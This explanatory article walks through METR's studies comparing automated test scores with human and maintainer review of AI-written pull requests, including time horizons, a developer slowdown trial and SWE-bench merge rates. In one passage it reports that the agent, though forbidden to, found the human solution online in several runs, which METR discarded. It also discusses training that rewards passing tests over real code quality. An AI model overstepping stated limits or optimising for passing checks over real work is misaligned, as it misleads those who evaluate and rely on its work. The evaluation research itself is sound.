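# METR's comparison of automated tests and human review for scoring AI-written pull requests

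## Early 2025: rising time horizons and slower developers

METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 compares automated tests with human review as ways of grading AI-written code. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Its researchers gave an AI agent 18 real software tasks. The agent passed the tests on 38% of its attempts, but none of the 15 submissions they reviewed by hand was usable without changes. The comparison bears on two METR findings from earlier that year that seemed hard to reconcile. In March, METR reported that the length of the software tasks AI models could finish by themselves was doubling about every seven months. In July, it reported that experienced programmers worked more slowly when they could use AI. Both findings concern the models of early 2025, which newer models have long since surpassed.

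### How code gets into a project

An open-source project keeps its code in a repository, a collection of files that outsiders can copy and propose changes to. Work usually starts from an issue, a note describing a bug to fix or a feature to build. A contributor changes a copy of the code to address the issue, then submits a pull request (PR), which is a set of proposed changes with a message explaining them. Patrick McKenzie, host of the podcast Complex Systems, describes that message in the 2025 episode *The great developer speed-up, with Joel Becker of METR* as a memo in which the contributor argues to the other developers that the code solves the problem and guides them through it.

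Programs do part of the checking. A test suite runs the code on known inputs and compares the results with the right answers. A linter flags breaches of house style, such as the wrong kind of indentation or constructions the project discourages because they tend to hide bugs. Then a person reviews the code and may ask for corrections. The reviewer is often a maintainer, someone who decides which changes enter the project. Once the contributor has made any corrections, the maintainer merges the PR, which adds the new code to the project. Code is mergeable when it could be merged without substantial further work.

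*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from pandas, a Python library for handling data. A function that computes correlations sometimes returned values well above 1, which is impossible for a correlation. A contributor submitted a PR that forced the results into the range from −1 to 1. The reviewer asked whether other functions needed a similar fix. A test of the correlation function could have confirmed that the fix worked, but it could not have shown whether other functions needed one.

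Many AI coding benchmarks score code with automated tests and no human review. SWE-bench Verified, one of the most widely used, consists of 500 real issues from 12 Python repositories. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the grading. The AI agent, meaning a model inside a scaffold (a program that gives it tools and lets it act in steps), receives the text of the issue and the project's code, then edits the files. A program then runs two sets of tests that the agent has not seen. The first set comes from the human PR that originally resolved the issue, and its tests fail on the old code and pass once the fix is in. The second set passes both before and after the human fix, so a failure there means the agent has broken something that used to work. The agent gets credit only if its code passes both sets.

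In one of the issues, a function in the algebra library sympy crashed on the expression (2*x)/(x-1). The test runs the function on that expression and checks that it returns the correct result. Any code that does so passes, even if it is ugly or poorly explained.

Tests can also be too strict. In an issue from the original benchmark, a user of the library scikit-learn asked why a function ignored one of its settings. The hidden test required a warning message in the exact wording that the human developers had settled on later, in a discussion the agent could not see. To remove such cases, OpenAI had 93 developers screen 1,699 issues and discarded 68.3% of them. The developers looked mostly for tests that reject good solutions and for vague issue descriptions. They could also flag tests that were easy to game, but they were not asked to judge whether a maintainer would want the code that passed.

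### Measuring models in human hours

Scores on different benchmarks are hard to compare, and developers of AI models tend to max out each benchmark within a few years. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed a common scale based on how long tasks take people. A model's 50% time horizon is the time people need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. A model with a one-hour horizon may need only a few minutes for a task that takes a skilled person an hour.

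The METR team assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files probably holds a password. Writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a program for testing financial trades, among the longest tasks, takes eight hours. The team timed the tasks using more than 800 attempts by skilled people, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which limits the effect of one very slow attempt. For 21 tasks, the researchers had to estimate the time themselves.

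Each model then tried each task about eight times, and a program scored every attempt. Where a task allowed partial credit, the researchers set a threshold at roughly human performance and counted anything below it as a failure. From these passes and failures they fitted a curve for each model, which in a simple form reads

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b}$$

Here *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. If *h* is 60 minutes and *b* is 1, then for a 15-minute task *t/h* is one quarter, so *p* is 1/1.25, or 80%. The chance of success falls to 50% for a 60-minute task and 20% for a 240-minute task. If *b* were 2 and the horizon stayed the same, it would be 94% at 15 minutes and 6% at 240.

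The example is close to a real case. Kwa and colleagues estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's leading model at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, and that it succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes. So a model with a horizon of "about one hour" could still often fail on quite short tasks.

The team plotted the horizons of the best models since 2019 against their release dates and found that the horizon had doubled every 212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. They were more confident in this growth rate than in any single model's horizon. All the models faced the same tasks, so an unusually hard set would lower every horizon together and barely change the growth rate. The growth rate also matters more for forecasts. Starting from OpenAI's o1 model, Kwa and colleagues calculated that halving the horizon would delay the arrival of month-long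 tasks by about 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years.

METR's researchers listed automatic scoring first among the differences between their tasks and real work, because tasks that a program can score tend to be less open-ended and to need less judgment. They also rated their longer tasks for "messiness" on 16 features, such as unclear goals or a changing environment. Each additional feature was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than the task's length would predict, although models improved at a similar pace on messier and cleaner tasks. Even the messy tasks were fairly tidy. In the podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (AXRP), Rein, who worked on both the March and the July study, mentions a colleague who would call none of the tasks messy because a program scores them all.

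### The developer trial

The July study by Becker and colleagues used a much more realistic setting. They recruited 16 developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour to carry on with their normal work. On average, the projects were about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for five years. Each developer listed real issues to resolve and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed on that issue. Defining the tasks in advance avoided a problem in earlier studies, which had counted lines of code or PRs. AI can increase both without getting any more work done.

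The developers completed 246 issues, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, at an average of two hours each. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their reported times covered all work up to an acceptable PR, including any corrections the reviewer asked for.

Developers took 19% longer to complete issues when they were allowed to use AI. They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts' forecasts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers predicting 38%.

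The 19% slowdown comes from a regression that adjusts for how long the developers had expected each issue to take. The raw averages differ by more, 34%, because the issues in the AI group happened to be slightly harder. With so few developers, the estimate is very uncertain. METR (2026) gives the confidence interval as 2% to 39%, so the true slowdown may have been slight. Its later data, though distorted by developers who declined to work without AI, suggest a speedup with newer tools. Several other analyses of the early-2025 data also found a slowdown. It seems safest to conclude that the large time savings everybody expected did not appear.

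Screen recordings showed that when AI was allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting the model, waiting for it and reading its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and 56% of them reported that they often had to make major changes to its code. On Complex Systems, Becker, who co-led the trial, said these developers want colleagues to see them as careful contributors, so they clean up or rewrite the AI's code until it meets the project's standard. By his account, that standard covers how well the new code connects with the rest of the project as well as its formatting.

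Other causes probably contributed to the slowdown. It was larger on the kinds of issues the developers already knew well, where they had less to gain from help. They also had years of unwritten knowledge about their projects that the model lacked, such as why an odd-looking line had to stay for compatibility with older software. Becker and colleagues found some evidence for five contributing factors and warned against relying heavily on any one of them.

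### Why the two findings seemed to clash

Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed about half of the one-hour tasks in METR's test suite. Many of the issues in the trial took about an hour, and on those issues, developers with access to the same model saved no time on average.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why that is odd. Suppose a developer gives every one-hour task to the model, spends 10 minutes on instructions and checking, and does the task by hand whenever the model fails. If the model succeeds half the time, the average task takes 10 minutes plus half of 60, or 40 minutes instead of 60, so the developer should save a third of the time.

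The two results do not strictly contradict each other, because the horizon measures AI working alone and the trial measured people working with AI. A person can waste time on a capable tool by writing poor instructions or continuing to use it after it has gone wrong. The developers in the trial were free to stop using the AI whenever it slowed them down, but they had no reason to because they believed it was speeding them up.

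A task's length on the horizon scale also depends on who is timed doing it. When Kwa and colleagues tested five issues from one of METR's own repositories, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the models' results fitted the contractors' times better. If the same ratio applied in the trial, an hour's work for one of its developers would count as 5 to 18 hours on the horizon scale. With *h* = 60 minutes and *b* = 1, the model's chance of success would then drop to between 17% and 5%, which would explain most of the puzzle. But five issues are not much evidence, and the 38% pass rate that METR found in August, on issues from the trial's own projects, is evidence against so large a correction.

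METR pursued the explanation that "completed" had two different meanings. In the calculation above, it meant that the work was finished, while in the horizon study it meant that the work passed automated scoring. Rein told AXRP that the two results probably conflicted less than they appeared to, and that automated scoring might be leading METR to overestimate what models can do.

In August METR offered a reason to expect such an overestimate. Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. The scores often come from a second model trained to imitate human preferences. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for a method that replaces the second model with a fixed checking program. The model being trained earns a reward only when the program confirms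 that its answer is right. For code, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the check runs unit tests, which test individual pieces of a program. Benchmarks use much the same check to grade the finished model.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics behind these methods, points out that such rewards usually capture only a narrow notion of quality. It is hard to write a test for whether documentation is clear. A model trained this way is rewarded for making the tests pass and gets nothing extra for code that a maintainer would enjoy reading.

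METR hypothesized that models are therefore better at work a program can check than at work it cannot, and that this accounts for part of the gap between the one-hour horizon and the developers' slowdown. This is plausible, since Kwa and colleagues had already suggested that reinforcement learning on outcomes might explain why horizons seemed to grow faster from 2024. If so, the same training could have raised the measured horizon more than the models' usefulness to a maintainer. But the March and July studies differed in their tasks, in who did the work and in how they judged it, so comparing them could not isolate the effect of the grading. To do that, METR had to grade one set of AI submissions both with automated tests and by human review.

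## August 2025: the same submissions scored by tests and by people

In the August experiment, METR had an AI agent work alone on 18 issues from the developer trial. The researchers ran the human authors' tests on the agent's code, then reviewed a sample of it by hand.

### How the experiment worked

Fifteen of the issues came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library for numerical and scientific computing with about 8 million lines of code. The other three came from hypothesis, a Python tool that generates inputs for tests, with about 100,000 lines. Human developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each issue, and 1.3 hours on average. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the human-written PRs for these issues changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in its own sample from SWE-bench Verified.

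METR used only issues whose human author had written unit tests, and picked the shortest ones first. For each issue, the researchers restored the project to its state just before the human change and installed the software it needed, so the agent could start work immediately. They also read every issue and judged that none required private knowledge to solve, since contributors to both projects discuss their work in public.

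The agent was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the main models used by developers in the trial, in a basic scaffold. It could view, search and edit files, and run Python code and operating system commands. METR spent a few hours refining the agent's instructions, which were to solve the issue, test the solution, run the project's linter if there was one, and submit a PR with evidence that the change worked.

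The agent never saw the reference tests, so it could not tailor its code to them. It had internet access, and the human solutions were on GitHub, which hosts both projects. The instructions forbade it to look at any code newer than its starting point, but in several runs it found the human PR anyway. METR discarded those runs, checked all the other runs on the same issues by hand, and discarded a few more.

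An attempt passed if it satisfied every reference test. For the human review, the researchers picked one attempt per issue at random and read 15 of the 18, skipping three for lack of time. They looked for five kinds of problem:

- missing or incorrect core functionality
- major parts of the change without adequate tests
- documentation that was missing or below the project's standard
- errors in formatting, linting or data types
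- any other quality problem likely to block a merge, such as code that is hard to read or breaks easily

Each answer was yes or no, and a PR counted as mergeable only if it had none of the five.

### What the tests and the reviewers found

The agent passed the tests on 38% of its attempts, with a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 57%. METR reviewed 15 submissions and found none mergeable. The 38% covers more attempts than the review did. Four of the 15 reviewed submissions had passed the tests, so for the same set of submissions, the test pass rate was 27% and the mergeable rate was zero.

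Those four submissions are the only direct evidence that tests accept code a reviewer would reject. Both methods rejected the other 11, so those are useful for studying the agent's habits but not for judging whether test scores are too generous.

| Problem | Failed the tests (11 PRs) | Passed the tests (4 PRs) |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality | 11 of 11 (100%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| Inadequate tests | 10 of 11 (91%) | 4 of 4 (100%) |
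| Documentation | 8 of 9 (89%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| Linting, formatting or types | 8 of 11 (73%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| Other code quality | 7 of 11 (64%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |

METR published the percentages, and the counts follow from the group sizes. The documentation row leaves out two issues that needed none.

Every submission had at least three of the five problems, and three submissions had all five. Excluding core functionality, both groups averaged three problems per submission. Code that worked was no better tested or documented than code that didn't, though four submissions are too few to rule out a modest difference. One of the four also had a fault in its core functionality that the tests missed.

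Some of the failures may have come from the instructions. The prompt did not mention documentation. It called for proof that the change worked, including any scripts the agent had used for testing, but not for new tests in the project's permanent test suite. Inadequate tests were the most common problem, in 14 of 15 submissions, and a clearer request might have prevented some of them. The instructions are less likely to explain the linting errors. The prompt included an instruction to run the linter, but 11 of the 15 submissions still had linting, formatting or type errors.

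The reviewers also estimated how long a person would need to make each submission mergeable. The average was 42 minutes overall and 26 minutes for the four that had passed the tests, with a minimum of 15. That implies about 48 minutes for the submissions that had failed, so the test results were somewhat informative about how much work was left. METR compared the 26 minutes with the 1.3 hours of the original work and concluded that about a third of the work remained even when the code passed. If the agent passed mainly on the shorter issues, the true share would be higher.

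Zero successes in so small a sample are compatible with a fairly high success rate. If a share *p* of all such submissions were mergeable, the chance of drawing *n* unmergeable ones in a row would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper end of a 95% confidence interval is the value of *p* that makes this chance 2.5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.025$$

For 15 submissions, *p* is about 22%, and for the four that passed the tests, it is about 60%. METR did not calculate these limits, and they are probably too narrow because most of the issues came from one project and resembled each other. The experiment therefore cannot show whether mergeable code is rare or common among submissions that pass. Even if 60% were mergeable, the tests would still be accepting a good deal of code that needed work.

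METR's main figure was at first a bar chart that hid this uncertainty by giving a confidence interval of 0 to 0. On August 13, 2025, METR replaced it with a diagram of how many submissions passed each stage and noted the error. David Rein, who posted the work on the forum LessWrong for METR, warned there that the sample was small: "I wouldn't take the absolute numbers too seriously". He stood by the general point that algorithmic scoring may often overestimate what models can do in software. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) also says that the agent's code "very rarely passed manual review", rather than that none of it passed.

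### A correct function that needed repair

One of the stdlib-js tasks was to write a function that extracts part of a string without splitting any characters. JavaScript stores many emoji as several units of text, and its built-in slicing function counts those units, so it can cut an emoji in half. The new function, sliceGraphemeClusters, had to count grapheme clusters, which are characters as a reader sees them. Given a string of three emoji (a tulip, a pizza and a pointing hand), a start position of 1 and an end position of 2, it should return the pizza, because counting starts at 0 and the end position is excluded.

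The human author had written 26 test cases in 10 categories. They include empty strings, positions past the end of the string, negative positions that count backward from the end, and emoji with skin tones. The agent's function passed all 26.

The human version counts the clusters with the library's existing function, numGraphemeClusters, then moves through the string one cluster at a time and copies those in the requested range. The agent's version lists the boundaries between clusters, then uses the list to cut out the whole range in one step. METR judged the two functionally identical and considered the tests thorough enough to be strong evidence that the agent's code was correct.

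The reviewers still found four of the five problems: inadequate tests, inadequate documentation, linting or formatting errors, and code that was longer than necessary. The code begins by checking that the first argument is a string and that the other two are whole numbers, which METR called redundant. It doesn't use numGraphemeClusters and adds its own helper function. It also checks for a count of zero, which can never occur because the line before adds one to the length of a list. None of this changes the result for a user, but maintainers would have more code to read and look after. The estimated repair time was 15 minutes.

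Another stdlib-js task shows a different limit of tests. The agent wrote a function that runs a given operation on each element of an array. Its version returns the array and skips empty slots, while the human version returns nothing and does not skip them. The six reference tests check neither behavior, and the issue does not specify which is correct. METR's reviewer was unsure, so a maintainer would have had to decide. The estimated repair time was 30 minutes.

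A submission can also fail the tests and still be close to finished. In hypothesis, a user wanted the tool to generate example values for a type alias, which is a new name for an existing type. The agent's fix was a few lines long and handled ordinary aliases correctly. It failed two tests because it ignored any custom generator that a user had registered for the alias. METR estimated that the repair would take 20 minutes, less than for the array function that had passed. The reviewers again found the agent's own tests inadequate, although a comment under the issue had named the file where new tests should go.

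### Whether the gap explains the slowdown

The pass rate supports part of METR's proposal that unfinished work of this kind helped slow down the trial's developers. For a model with a 60-minute horizon, the curve from the time-horizon study (with *b* = 1) predicts a 43% success rate on a 78-minute task, and the agent passed 38% of the time. When graded by tests, these issues were therefore about as hard for the model as METR's other tasks of similar length, although the interval around the 38% is wide. This makes unusual difficulty a less obvious explanation for the developers' poor results with AI.

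The repair times fit the trial's 19% slowdown less well. A developer who hands an issue to the agent and repairs the result should spend an average of 42 minutes on repairs, against 78 for doing the work from scratch, which saves 36 minutes, or 46%. A 19% slowdown would instead turn the 78 minutes into about 93. The developer would have to spend another 51 minutes on prompting, waiting, reading the code and deciding what to do with it, or on repairs that took longer than the reviewers estimated.

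The gap is smaller if developers throw away code that fails the tests. If they repair only the 4 in 15 submissions that pass, at 26 minutes each, and write the rest themselves, at 78 minutes each, the average is about 64 minutes per issue, not counting time spent on anything else.

| What the developer does with the agent's code | Minutes of repair and rewriting | Extra minutes that would cancel the saving | Extra minutes needed for a 19% slowdown |
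|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs all of it | 42 | 36 | 51 |
| Repairs what passes, rewrites the rest | 64 | 14 | 29 |

The trial's screen recordings give some idea of this extra time. When AI was allowed, according to Becker and colleagues, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and about 4% waiting for it. That is roughly 12 minutes of a 93-minute issue, and the repair estimates already include some of the cleanup. Prompting adds more. Even so, 51 minutes seems too high, and reaching 29 would require losing substantial time elsewhere, such as on long failed attempts. One developer reported wasting at least an hour trying to solve an issue with AI before reverting all the changes and doing the work himself.

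METR called its repair estimates very rough, and they could well be too low. Its reviewers could see what was missing by looking at the finished human PR. A developer using AI on a new issue has no such reference and must find the problems before fixing them. Three quarters of the trial's developers told Becker and colleagues that they read every line of AI code they used. On the other hand, the project's own developers might fix a familiar kind of problem faster than METR's staff expected.

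Burckhardt, a core developer of stdlib, was one of its two participants in the trial. In *Using AI in the development of stdlib*, he argues that agents can easily do the first 80% of many programming tasks, but that the remaining 20% requires a detailed understanding of the project. That 20% includes following unwritten conventions and reusing existing functions, which is where the string-slicing code fell short. He also lost time while the agent was working, which repair estimates don't include. On one task, the agent went in circles trying to write a linting rule, and he had to watch it instead of doing something else.

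Burckhardt's account also contains evidence against generalizing from the agent in METR's August study. He used the same model through Cursor and was impressed by how well it followed stdlib's conventions and how reliably it fixed linting errors. METR's agent often failed at these tasks, mostly on issues from the same library. Cursor's tools, Burckhardt's project instructions or his guidance may explain the difference.

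METR's agent also worked alone, while the trial's developers could correct the AI halfway through or ask it for only part of a solution. Becker and colleagues report that the developers used Cursor's agent mode on 55% of the issues where AI was allowed. A calculation that assumes the agent attempts the whole issue first therefore fits many of those issues poorly. The August results make the slowdown less surprising because they show how much work could remain after the tests passed, but they do not show that this work was large enough to cause the slowdown.

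### Limits of the comparison

Old projects with many contributors, like these two, depend on strict rules for tests, documentation and style. METR acknowledged that agents may do better where standards are looser. Burckhardt would worry less about polish in an isolated piece of code with well-defined behavior, since anyone can throw it away and rewrite it if it causes trouble. METR also considered whether strict standards might matter less once AI agents do most of the programming, but thought this somewhat unlikely because the standards seem generally useful as a project grows.

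The choice of issues may have helped the agent. METR pointed out that a task with many good tests is probably more clearly defined than the average one, and much real code has few explicit tests. Good tests also make algorithmic scoring more trustworthy, so a pass would be less reliable in a project with weak tests.

Better tools and instructions might have improved the results. METR did little to tune the agent and suggested that project-specific prompts with good examples could narrow the gap between the two scores. It described the setup as realistic, with a decent, standard scaffold, and did not present the results as the best the model could do. The score of zero therefore applies to one model in one basic setup.

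The agent also had only one attempt. METR noted that some problems might be easy to fix once someone pointed them out, for instance by telling the agent it had forgotten the documentation. The experiment did not test how many the agent would fix after one round of comments.

Finally, METR's staff were not maintainers of either project, and they knew that an AI had written the code. They also did not grade any human PRs in the same way, which matters because human PRs often need changes too. In the developer trial, people spent an average of 9 minutes revising their work after review when they had worked without AI, and 15 minutes when AI was allowed, a difference that Becker and colleagues did not find statistically significant. Some human PRs would presumably not have been mergeable as they stood. Without a human score for comparison, nobody can tell how much of the agent's score of zero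 reflects the strictness of the standard. METR addressed this in its 2026 study by having project maintainers review human and AI code without telling them which was which.

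## March 2026: project maintainers review code that passed the tests

For its second study, METR recruited four active maintainers by cold email. Two work on scikit-learn, one on the documentation generator Sphinx, and one on the testing tool pytest. Together they reviewed 296 AI-written PRs for 95 issues in SWE-bench Verified and decided whether they would merge each one. They also reviewed 47 golden patches, the human-written changes that originally resolved some of the same issues. METR told them that some PRs came from people, but not which ones.

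On average, the models' success rate was 24.2 percentage points lower in the maintainers' reviews than on the automated tests, after METR adjusted for how often the same maintainers rejected human-written code.

### What changed since August

Unlike METR's August experiment, the new study used reviewers who decide which code enters these projects, and it covered five models instead of one. It also used a benchmark whose scores AI companies advertise and many people quote, so its results apply directly to those scores.

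The two studies don't form a trend, because the 2026 tasks were much smaller, averaging about 17 changed lines compared with more than 500 in the earlier study. A short bug fix is less likely to have missing documentation or clumsy structure, so a better score in 2026 would not show that the models had improved.

METR used existing agent runs from the research group Epoch AI for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the original version, from June 2024), Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers read all 265 usable patches that had passed the tests, from 30 for the oldest model to 63 for the newest. The other 31 of the 296 patches they read appear to be ones that had failed, which they read as a check on the tests. METR assumed that the maintainers would have rejected all the remaining failures.

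Some conditions favored the agents. METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which had been the most common fault in August, and removed stray debugging files from the patches. Other conditions put the agents at a disadvantage. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise after a review. The scaffold was also not the best available. Epoch AI's benchmark page, *SWE-bench Verified*, records a major upgrade in February 2026 that raised scores significantly. METR guessed that the older scaffold lowered test scores and merge rates about equally.

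The maintainers also worked with old versions of their projects and could not run the usual automated checks, though METR told them that the code had passed a set of tests. This could have lowered or raised the approval rate. A cautious maintainer might reject code for lack of evidence, and another might miss an error that a linter would have caught.

Because of these conditions, METR did not conclude that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code. It thought better prompts could probably fix many of the problems. It claimed only that a model that scores 60% on SWE-bench Verified would not, used in this way, resolve 60% of issues to a maintainer's satisfaction.

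### The golden baseline

The maintainers merged only 68% of the golden patches, although their projects had already accepted all of them. Most of the disagreement seems to have been about finishing touches. On average, the maintainers rated the golden patches as 90% of the way to being mergeable, and they rated about 85% of the patches as at least 80% of the way there.

This 68% is the golden baseline. METR divided each model's merge rate by it:

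$$\text{adjusted merge rate} = \frac{\text{share merged}}{0.68}$$

If the maintainers merged 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate would be 34/68, or 50%. The test scores need no adjustment, since all the golden patches pass the tests.

The average gap between the test pass rate and the maintainers' merge rate was 34.9 percentage points before the adjustment and 24.2 after it. Together, these gaps imply that the models passed the tests about 58% of the time and wrote code the maintainers would merge about 23% of the time, or 33% after adjustment. So the maintainers merged roughly two in five of the AI patches that had passed, compared with two in three of the human ones. METR says that roughly half of the passing PRs would not be merged even after adjustment, but the share implied by these figures is a little over 40%.

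METR's error bars leave out the uncertainty in the baseline. With 47 patches, the baseline's 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 80%, so the adjusted rate for the model in the example could be anywhere from 42% to 63%. The maintainers may also have recognized some golden patches, since the code is already in their projects. That would make the baseline too high and the adjusted gap too wide. But even a baseline of 54% would leave a gap of about 16 points, so noise in the human reviews is unlikely to account for the whole difference.

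### Reasons for rejection

The maintainers gave a main reason for rejecting each PR: the code didn't properly resolve the issue, it broke something else, or its quality was too low. Low-quality code includes code that is too long or ignores the project's conventions, like the string-slicing function from August. Many rejections were for basic functional errors that the tests had missed, according to The Decoder's news report on the study, *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*.

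METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a patch as a success if it passed the tests and a maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to mergeable. The unadjusted gap narrowed from 34.9 points to 23.8. About a third of the gap therefore came from patches that the maintainers considered nearly finished.

The mix of problems changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches had faults in their core functionality. Claude Opus 4 barely raised the share of patches that the maintainers would merge, but more of its patches passed the tests and fell short only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality, and GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Claude models.

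The adjusted gap also varied by project, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had only one reviewing maintainer each, so the effect of the project's standards can't be separated from the reviewer's own strictness.

### Time horizons under maintainer review

METR then recalculated the models' 50% time horizons, once with the test results and once with the maintainers' decisions.

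| Model | Horizon under tests (minutes) | Horizon under maintainers (minutes) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 | 4 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 39 | 2 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 | 8 | 6 |

The ratios come from rounded horizons, which is why METR gives the last one as roughly 7.

The ratio of test-based to maintainer-based horizons rises from 2 to 20 over the first four models, then falls to 6. The peak is GPT-5, which has the second-longest horizon under tests and ties for the shortest under maintainers. The ratio is neither constant, which would mean that tests overstate horizons but give the right doubling time, nor steadily rising, which would mean that mergeable work is growing more slowly than test results suggest.

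Any trend depends heavily on the oldest model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had a test horizon of 4 minutes and a maintainer horizon of 2 minutes. From that model to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the test horizon grew about twelvefold and the maintainer horizon fourfold. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, they grew by factors of 1.6 and 1.3. The difference in growth is therefore weak evidence about doubling times.

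The time horizons are uncertain because the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are so similar in length. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that the benchmark's annotators expected 39% of the issues to take less than 15 minutes, 52% to take between 15 minutes and an hour, and 8% to take one to four hours. They expected only three of the 500 issues to take longer. METR replaced each range with its geometric mean, so every issue in the 15-to-60-minute group counts as a 30-minute task.

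That leaves very few distinct task lengths to fit a curve to. If maintainers reject most of a model's patches even in the shortest group, the 50% point must lie at a shorter length, where there are no data. METR then has to extrapolate, and a small change in the curve's slope can change the result a lot. The annotators' guesses may also be wrong. Brand and Denain note that when METR had engineers fix four of the "under 15 minutes" issues, the fixes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes.

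METR mentions no golden-baseline adjustment for these horizons. If it made none, the horizons are also shorter because the maintainers rejected a third of human code. METR considered it a robust finding that tests greatly overstate the level of the horizon, which seems right, but the exact factor of 6 or 7 should not be taken literally.

The Decoder quotes Joel Becker, a co-author of the study, as saying that gaps of two to ten times close quickly because AI capabilities double every three to six months. At that pace, a sixfold gap would close in about 2.6 doublings, or 8 to 16 months. This assumes that mergeable work improves as fast as test results do, which the study could not establish.

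### Whether the gap was growing

METR fitted straight lines to the two sets of success rates and found that the maintainers' line rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly, with a standard error of 5.5. The difference is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%. Other ways of dividing the data produced quite different results.

| Data used | Average gap (points) | How much more slowly merge rates rose (points per year) | Standard error |
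|---|---|---|---|
| All five models, adjusted | 24.2 | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| All five models, unadjusted | 34.9 | 15.5 | 4.6 |
| State-of-the-art models only | 20.6 | 4.1 | 12.1 |
| scikit-learn issues only | 18.3 | −12.1 | 10.0 |
| Sphinx issues only | 23.3 | 21.4 | 7.6 |
| pytest issues only | 43.1 | 23.7 | 10.5 |

The last four rows use adjusted rates. The test score is higher than the merge rate in every row, but the difference in growth is much less stable. The third row leaves out GPT-5, which was not state of the art on this benchmark when it came out, and the difference in growth shrinks to well within the margin of error. For scikit-learn, the sign reverses because the merge rate rose faster than the test score.

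Even a lag of 9.6 points a year would not show that models were getting worse at turning passing code into mergeable code. METR's figures imply that test scores rose by about 28 points a year and that the adjusted merge rate averaged 58% of the test score. If that proportion had stayed constant, merge rates would have risen by 58% of 28, or about 16 points a year. They would then have lagged test scores by about 12 points a year, which is more than 9.6.

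The time horizons were also inconclusive. METR's confidence interval for the difference in doubling time runs from −158 to 2 months, a range METR called too wide to take seriously.

The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* drew a bolder conclusion from the same merge rates, arguing that they show a possible step up in late 2024 and no improvement since early 2025. To test this, the author repeatedly fitted curves to four of the five models and measured how far each curve missed the fifth. The average squared error was 0.0129 for a rising line, 0.0117 for a single step, and 0.0100 for a flat line. Because the step and the flat line both had lower errors than the rising line, the author concluded that language models had not improved at programming for over a year.

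Five models are too few to support that. The three scores correspond to typical errors of about 11.4, 10.8 and 10.0 percentage points, so the best score was only slightly ahead. The flat line also scored better than the step that the post reported in the chart, which suggests that the test would have trouble detecting a real improvement. The method also puts sloping lines at a disadvantage in a sample like this one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out eight months before the next model, so when it is left out, the line must be extended far beyond the remaining points to predict its result.

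The choice of models also affects the trend. GPT-5 is the only OpenAI model, and its poor result near the end of the period pulls any trend down. The maintainer horizons of the four Claude models went from 2 minutes to 6, then 4, then 8, which looks like uneven improvement. Merge rates can also stay flat while the code gets better, because one serious fault is enough for a rejection. Claude Opus 4, for example, produced more patches that worked but still fell short on quality.

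Entropic Thoughts acknowledged claims of another jump with newer models, but made the fair point that nobody had measured those models' merge rates as carefully. METR's data stop at September 2025, so they don't show whether such a jump occurred.

### Tests that reject good code

METR assumed that every patch that failed the tests was unmergeable, which would make the models look worse than they are if some tests were too strict. To check this assumption, the maintainers read 31 failing patches for 27 issues and found one issue (3.7%) where the tests had rejected valid code. Correcting for an error rate of that size hardly changed the results.

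The check covered only 27 failing patches, and METR had not chosen them at random. Maintainers would have merged one of them, so the 95% confidence interval for the merge rate reaches about 19%. If maintainers would have merged 19% of all failing patches, the adjusted gap would shrink from 24 percentage points to about 12.

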